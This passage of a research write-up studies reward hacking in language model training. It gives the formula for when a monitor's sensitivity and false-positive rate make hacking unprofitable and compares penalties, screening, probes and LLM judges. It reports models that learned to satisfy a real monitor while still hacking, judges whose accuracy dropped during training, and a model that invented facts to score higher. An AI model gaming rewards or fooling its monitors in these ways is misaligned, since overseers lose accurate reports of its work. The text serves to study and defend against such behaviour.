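In Wong and colleagues' programming task, a program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The standard penalty was also 3 points. If p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and both kinds of program compile, the average rewards are

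honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3f
hack: 0.5 + 3 − 3s.

Hacking therefore has a lower average reward than honest work only if s − f > 1 − p. At a success rate p of 35%, the monitor's sensitivity s must exceed its false-positive rate f by more than 0.65. A monitor that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer has a difference of 0.8, and the average reward is 1.25 for an honest attempt and 0.8 for a hack. At 70% accuracy the difference is only 0.4, and hacking has the higher average reward.

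The formula treats s and f as fixed, which held only for simulated monitors. Wong and colleagues made these by reversing the correct label at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A model can learn a real monitor's systematic errors but not random ones, and the models sometimes learned to satisfy the real monitor while still hacking. Most runs with a basic probe or language model judge ended in hacking.

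A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well training with it would work. Four language model judges did about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but training with them gave different results. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge later solved 19.4% of problems without the loophole, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B.

A second judge was not an independent check either. In three runs monitored by Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Evaluators who use a monitor in training still need to measure the true goal directly at the end.

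Light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed it better, but with a penalty of twice the usual weight that rose with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Screening carried less risk of such degeneration when the monitor was a probe, although the model still hacked in some runs. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

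In an earlier benchmark, from December 2025, the same team compared the two methods on a similar task. At equal monitor accuracy, penalties prevented hacking more reliably, while screening left the models about 2.3 percentage points better at programming. Models also programmed better when the monitors were more accurate, but monitor accuracy had no significant relationship with the amount of hacking. In most runs, the model either barely hacked or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%.

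That benchmark used only three seeds per setting. A method that fails in 30% of runs has a 34% chance of succeeding in all of three runs, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all of ten. A probe penalty prevented hacking in all three of the early runs, but hacking occurred in most of the later probe runs. Chance variation between seeds may not fully explain the difference, because the early probe was trained on examples of the same task and the later one on general examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, it prevented hacking in reruns with the same three seeds.

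They also tried easier problems, which give the model more honest successes to learn from. Without a monitor, the model hacked in 60% of runs on the easiest set and 100% on the hardest. Combining easier problems with more sensitive or more capable monitors worked well on some other tasks, but no method removed hacking entirely without some loss of performance.

One of those tasks shows how much the verdict can depend on how performance is measured. The model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail, factual accuracy and quality, with detail counting double in the flawed reward. After training without a monitor, its accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11 because it invented facts, but its total under the intended, equally weighted reward rose from 0.96 to 1.46. Wong and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it would count as an improvement if policies were labeled by the total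 alone.

### What to fix in advance and report

These problems mostly call for decisions that researchers can make before they train the first policy.

| Decide before the test | Report afterwards |
|---|---|
| What counts as a hack, and which measure of the true goal decides | Every component of that measure, and its error rates for each policy |
| How many independently trained policies to test | The result of every run, including those that failed or degenerated |
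| How to make the hacking policies and controls | General ability before and after training, and distance by more than one measure |
| Which diagnostic is the main one, and its threshold | Results for all the diagnostics tried, and false positives at that threshold on new data |
| Which harmless cases to include | Counts of alarms for each kind of case, and the share of alarms that would be right at several base rates |
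| The smallest effect that would matter | An interval for the effect that reflects variation between policies |

To report a useful negative result, a study needs to define the smallest effect that would matter. If researchers decide that a correlation below 0.3 is too weak to use, an interval of −0.1 to 0.2 would justify dropping the diagnostic, but with the Wordle interval of 0.00 to 0.74 they would need more data.

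Researchers should also keep the trained models, not just the code and the scores. The weights of the retracted Wordle policy were lost, so a second evaluation could not be run to check whether the first measurement was wrong or that particular policy really had lost performance.
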